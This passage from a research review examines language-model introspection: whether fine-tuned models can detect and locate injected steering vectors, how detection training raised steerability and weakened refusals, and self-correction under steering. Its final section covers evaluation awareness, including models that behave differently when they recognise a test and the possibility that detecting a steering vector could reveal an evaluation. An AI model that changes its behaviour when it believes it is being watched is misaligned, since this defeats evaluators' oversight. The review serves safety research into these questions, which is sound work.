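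The test used new concepts but the same 100 sentences as training, each of which appeared about 100 times in a single pass through the training data. The researchers argue that a fixed pool rules out gains from memorising which sentences go with which concepts. However, a model could still learn what the activations for those sentences normally look like, which would make any change easier to spot. The prompt wording was also the same in training and testing. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* gives a reason to test other formats. Its probes on randomly initialised networks reached 21% to 29% accuracy on new numbered sentences, where guessing scores 11%, but only 11% to 12% when the sentence labels were removed.

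Those random networks also weaken the paper's conclusion that 1B models already contain what they need for introspection and only lack the right training signal, because a probe could locate the perturbed sentence in them above chance. In OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right on 98.3% of trials very early in pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance. Attention spreads traces of a perturbation to later tokens in almost any transformer. Fine-tuning may only need to connect those traces to the right number, which would be consistent with how little training the 1B model needed.

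A model can also pick the perturbed sentence because it seems odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises this objection to detection tests, and informal experiments by readers of Godet's original five-sentence test suggest that it applies to localisation too. Untrained Qwen 2.5 14B picked the perturbed sentence 89.2% of the time when asked where the injected thought was, and 90.0% when asked which sentence was most abstract. It did so only 4.6% of the time when asked which sentence it preferred, so the vector did not simply attract every answer. Another reader put typos in one sentence without perturbing any activations, and the model picked that sentence every time when asked about an injected thought. When one sentence had a vector and another had typos, it chose the one with typos on 93.8% of trials.

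These tests have not been peer-reviewed, and none used a fine-tuned model. Training might teach a model to ignore odd text, since every training example pairs ordinary sentences with a real injection. It might equally strengthen the tendency to choose whichever sentence stands out. Adding a misspelt sentence to the trained models' test would show which of these effects training has.

### Effects on general ability

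The researchers checked for damage with two standard benchmarks: MMLU, which tests knowledge across many school and professional subjects, and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. They describe the losses as negligible, but for the 8B model, whether that is true depends on the version.

| Llama 8B | MMLU | Change | Winogrande | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
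| Untrained | 69.6% | | 73.8% | |
| Concept vectors, random layers | 67.7% | −1.9 | 74.0% | +0.2 |
| Concept vectors and names, random layers | 68.6% | −1.0 | 76.4% | +2.6 |
| Concept vectors, fixed layer | 61.8% | −7.8 | 75.2% | +1.4 |

The random-layer models lost little, but the fixed-layer model lost 7.8 points on MMLU and had a smaller gain in localisation. The best 1B model scored 46.7% on MMLU and 60.6% on Winogrande, compared with 60.4% on Winogrande for the untrained 1B model. The other trained 1B models scored between 43.6% and 48.1% on MMLU and between 57.6% and 62.0% on Winogrande.

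All the Winogrande scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with a test of 500 questions. On a test that size, a score near 74% has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so none of the Winogrande changes is clearly a gain or a loss.

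## Whether a model that detects steering can resist it

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that detection training made models easier to steer. They tested five of their seven trained models, and all five gave the answer they were steered towards more often after the training than before.

### Steering towards wrong answers

The researchers took 150 questions from PopQA, a public set of factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. They built a vector for each wrong answer using the same method as for the training concepts, and added it while the model answered. They measured the share of runs in which the model gave that wrong answer, testing every question at six strengths from 4 to 32. Because training changes a model's activations, they built one set of vectors with the adapter off and another with it on, and scaled both to the usual length of a concept vector.

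| Model | Steered answers, untrained | Steered answers, trained | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% | 14 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% | 4 |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that detection training itself may make models easier to steer, because steerability increased most in Gemma, which they describe as the model with the strongest detection. But Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections than Gemma, and its steerability increased about half as much. Qwen 2.5 7B detected almost as many as Gemma, and its steerability changed the least. Gemma does stand out for how much general ability it lost in training.

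The researchers attribute the increase partly to very strong steering making untrained models produce garbled or off-topic text. At a strength of 32, this happened in 55% of the replies from untrained Qwen 2.5 32B. The scoring counts a garbled reply the same as a correct one, because neither is the targeted wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent at the same strength, but a disproportionate share of their fluent answers were the steered ones.

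A model can give fewer steered answers without becoming more resistant to steering, and this can distort the score. *full_3b* (JacoDuToit, 2026), the description page for an adapter published online, gives figures for untrained Qwen 2.5 3B. When the steering strength rose from 1.0 to 1.6, steered answers fell from 81% to 52%, but correct answers also fell, from 1% to 0%. Replies that were neither correct nor steered rose from 17% to 48%.

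If garbled text fully explained the gap between trained and untrained models, the gap should almost disappear at strengths of 4 and 8, where untrained models are presumably still fluent. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report only the average over all six strengths, so we can't check this. They also don't report how often the models answered correctly. A fall in correct answers after training would show that the models had become easier to steer, not just more fluent.

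The test also doesn't show that the models detected the vectors but failed to resist them, because the researchers didn't ask the models about injections during these runs. Detection seems likely, since Gemma detected nearly all concept vectors at a strength of only 2. But two of the six strengths, 24 and 32, were higher than any used in training.

### Weaker refusals without any steering

In a test closer to safety work, the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B 100 requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse as harmful. Without steering, the original model complied with 1% of them, and the model trained to detect steering complied with 23%. With 100 requests, the trained model's true rate could be roughly 16% to 32%, so chance can't explain the difference. Detection training had weakened the model's refusals, even though half of the training examples were ordinary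 instructions and answers. Earlier studies had found that even light fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and in a post about the work, Fonseca Rivera and Africa call the safeguards of these older models "a little fragile".

They then added a vector that pushes the model towards compliance. The trained model complied 32 to 36 points more often than the untrained one at every steering strength, but it already complied 22 points more often without steering.

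It is less clear that training made the model more sensitive to the vector. At the highest strength, steering added 18 percentage points to the untrained model's compliance rate (from 1% to 19%) and 32 to the trained model's (from 23% to 55%). But it multiplied the untrained model's odds of complying by about 23 and the trained model's by about 4. The factor of 23 is very uncertain because the untrained model complied with only one of 100 requests without steering. The firm result is that training reduced refusals even without steering, and the researchers measured that in only one model.

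### The cost in general ability

Detection training hurt Gemma 2 9B's performance the most. Its score on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. Guessing would score 25% on this multiple-choice test, so Gemma lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models lost less. Llama 8B also lost much less under Introspection Fine-Tuning, which used a smaller adapter and fewer examples.

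The researchers recovered part of the loss by weakening the adapter after training. If W is an original weight matrix and ΔW is the change that the adapter makes to it, the scaled model uses

W' = W + sΔW

where s = 1 is the full adapter and s = 0 is the untrained model.

| Scale s | GSM8K | MMLU | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 82.8% | 73.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 70.9% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 66.5% | 67.0% | 77% |
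| 0.9 | 33.2% | 58.0% | 100% |
| 1 (full adapter) | 13.0% | 51.1% | 95% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa call 0.9 a favourable setting, since the model keeps its ability to detect injections and gains 7 points on MMLU and 20 on GSM8K. But these gains recover only about 30% of what it had lost on each benchmark, leaving it 16 points below the untrained model on MMLU and 50 below on GSM8K. At 0.7, most of the lost benchmark performance returns, but the model misses almost a quarter of the injections.

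The paper doesn't report the PopQA test at reduced scales, though it would be easy to run. If the rate of steered answers at a scale of 0.7 fell towards the untrained model's 14.1% while detection stayed at 77%, the extra steerability would look like a by-product of damage rather than of detection.

### Why detection did not bring resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations, one of which is that the model's report of steering does not affect its answer. In their account, the later layers turn an injected vector into a signal that the model can put into words, but nothing uses that signal to cancel the vector's effect on other tokens. This could explain why trained models are no better at resisting steering, but not why they are worse, because a report with no influence on the answer would leave steering as effective as before.

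The other explanation is that fine-tuning damages the model generally. The adapter changes the same layers that recall facts and produce refusals, so it may partly overwrite both. This would explain the lost refusals and the benchmark scores, and it could make correct answers easier for steering to change.

The models were also not trained to resist steering. They learned to report a vector when asked about one, but no training example required them to answer an ordinary question correctly with a vector in place. Fonseca Rivera and Africa expect that closing the gap between detection and resistance will require training for resistance directly.

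The training may even have rewarded failure on the PopQA test, because thousands of examples taught the models to name the injected concept, which is the wrong answer in that test. Thompson and colleagues saw something similar when they asked their naming-trained model for the opposite of an injected concept and it replied with the concept itself. Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't discuss this possibility.

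Their study has no control that would separate these explanations. The most useful one would be a second adapter of the same size, trained for the same number of steps on an unrelated task with equally short answers, such as naming the language of a sentence. The other half of its data should be the same ordinary instructions. If this adapter increased steered answers and weakened refusals as much as detection training did, the cause would be general damage. If it did not change the models, the cause would be something specific to learning detection. An adapter trained to detect without naming, like those Thompson and colleagues made, would then show whether the naming examples were responsible.

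Neither control would show whether a model could use its detection signal to resist steering if it had a reason to. Testing this requires training a model to resist.

### Training for resistance directly

JacoDuToit trained Qwen 2.5 3B to resist steering, on a small scale. He applied steering vectors on 70% of the training examples and rewarded the model for giving the same answer it gives without steering. The table shows results on vectors not used in training.

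| Strength | Correct, untrained | Correct, trained | Steered, untrained | Steered, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84% | 97% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 66% | 73% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 44% | 81% | 34% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 26% | 74% | 39% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 4% | 52% | 54% |

Training can therefore increase resistance to some extent, and the resistance carries over to new vectors. It fades quickly as steering strength increases. At a strength of 1.6, above the training range, the trained model gave the steered answer slightly more often than the untrained one.

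The evidence is thin because it comes from one unreviewed training run, and the 2,754 trials at each strength appear to reuse the same 17 questions. The model still answered all 17 correctly without steering, but its true error rate could be as high as 16%. JacoDuToit reports no results on broader benchmarks, so the adapter may have side effects like those in Gemma. The experiment didn't involve detection, so it doesn't show whether noticing a vector helps a model resist it.

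The developer of *aware-resistant-v1*, an adapter for Qwen 2.5 7B, claims that the model can name the injected concept and still answer the question correctly in the same reply. Nobody appears to have checked this independently. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had trouble with this kind of training because steering a model while it learns can also change the behaviour it learns, and their models tended to lose fluency. They don't expect a sufficiently advanced model to have the same weaknesses, but they offer no experiment to support this.

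### Self-correction in a larger model

Some resistance to steering appears without training for it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models with no such training 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic on every token of the reply. A second language model looked for explicit restarts in the replies and scored each attempt out of 100. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders and set the strength of each so that a typical first attempt scored about 30.

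In one run, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a reasonable explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, despite a stray reference to optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered replies, and the final attempt was better than the first in about half of those, which gives a success rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. With no steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 replies. The researchers can't tell whether the difference comes from size, architecture or training. They counted only explicit restarts, so the figures exclude any replies in which a model drifted back to the subject without comment.

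A control experiment suggests that reading its own off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, so a restart does not necessarily mean that the model detected the steering vector. The researchers took the opening of an off-topic steered reply, gave it to the same model as the start of its own answer, and removed the steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in similar runs with the steering on. Its corrections also succeeded about 95% of the time without the vector and about 50% of the time with it.

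A model's recovery after a restart is harder to explain by text alone. McKenzie and colleagues compared continuations under steering, using 447 runs in which the model had corrected itself. Continuations scored 8.7 on average with no helpful text before them, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own text following its correction. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery. The remainder may be smaller than it looks, because they selected runs whose corrections had succeeded. The model's own text was therefore chosen partly for its quality, while the comparison text was not.

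Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the subject if it drifted raised its rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on invented examples of replies that go off-topic and recover. The more of these examples it saw, the more often it restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. As in the detection studies, no training example required the model to answer well while being steered, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest training under active steering as the next experiment.

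### What evaluators may assume

Evaluators use steering partly because some models behave better when they recognise a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints, which are optional notes in code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. A steering vector made the model act as though it were in ordinary use, even when the prompt clearly indicated a test. Anthropic also used steering on Claude Opus 4.6, and reports in the system card that suppressing the model's representations of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

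Such tests assume that the model doesn't notice the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa worry that a model that notices might become more suspicious that it is being evaluated, in which case the vector meant to hide the test would reveal it. They advise treating any method that depends on invisible steering as potentially temporary. Unlike removing clues from a prompt, adding a vector always changes the activations the model computes with.

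For detection to spoil an evaluation, a model would have to detect the steering vector while working on something else, without being asked about injections. It would also have to take the vector as a sign of a test and behave differently as a result. The training experiments support only the ability to detect. Nobody has shown that detecting steering changes a trained model's ordinary behaviour.

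The PopQA results are somewhat reassuring, but less than they seem, because the test required a model to overcome the exact content that the vector was pushing. A model that wanted to look good in an evaluation would only need to be more careful in general, which it might manage even if it couldn't cancel the vector.

Steering detection probably does not affect most current evaluations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models on thousands of labelled injections, and no developer appears to have announced such training for a released model. Their detector also missed some types of vector, and nobody has tested it on behaviour vectors. However, Claude Opus 4.1 detected some injections without such training, and ordinary preference training gave OLMo a limited ability to detect them.

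An evaluator can reasonably assume that an ordinary model will not usually mention a steering vector, but the model may still have an internal trace of one. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the late layers carried a strong signal of steering that the replies almost never mentioned. Evaluators also need to recheck for each new model that it does not usually mention steering. Fine-tuning a copy of the model to report steering is a poor way to check this, because the training changes the behaviour under test. The 22-point rise in compliance after this training is larger than many of the effects that a safety evaluation would look for.

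A more direct check is to repeat the evaluation with a vector of similar strength for an unrelated concept. If the model also becomes more cautious under that vector, it may be reacting to the steering itself. Evaluators can also search steered replies for restarts, since a reply in which the model has corrected itself no longer shows the steered behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues point out that self-correction might protect a model from a malicious vector but could also undo a beneficial one, because the model has no way to tell them apart.

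A line in the system prompt can also make a model treat a test as ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to output a marker when it takes a prompt for an evaluation. Adding a line that denied this was an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset, and steering vectors were less effective. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. But the model can read the denial, and if it distrusts the denial, it could treat it as evidence of a test.
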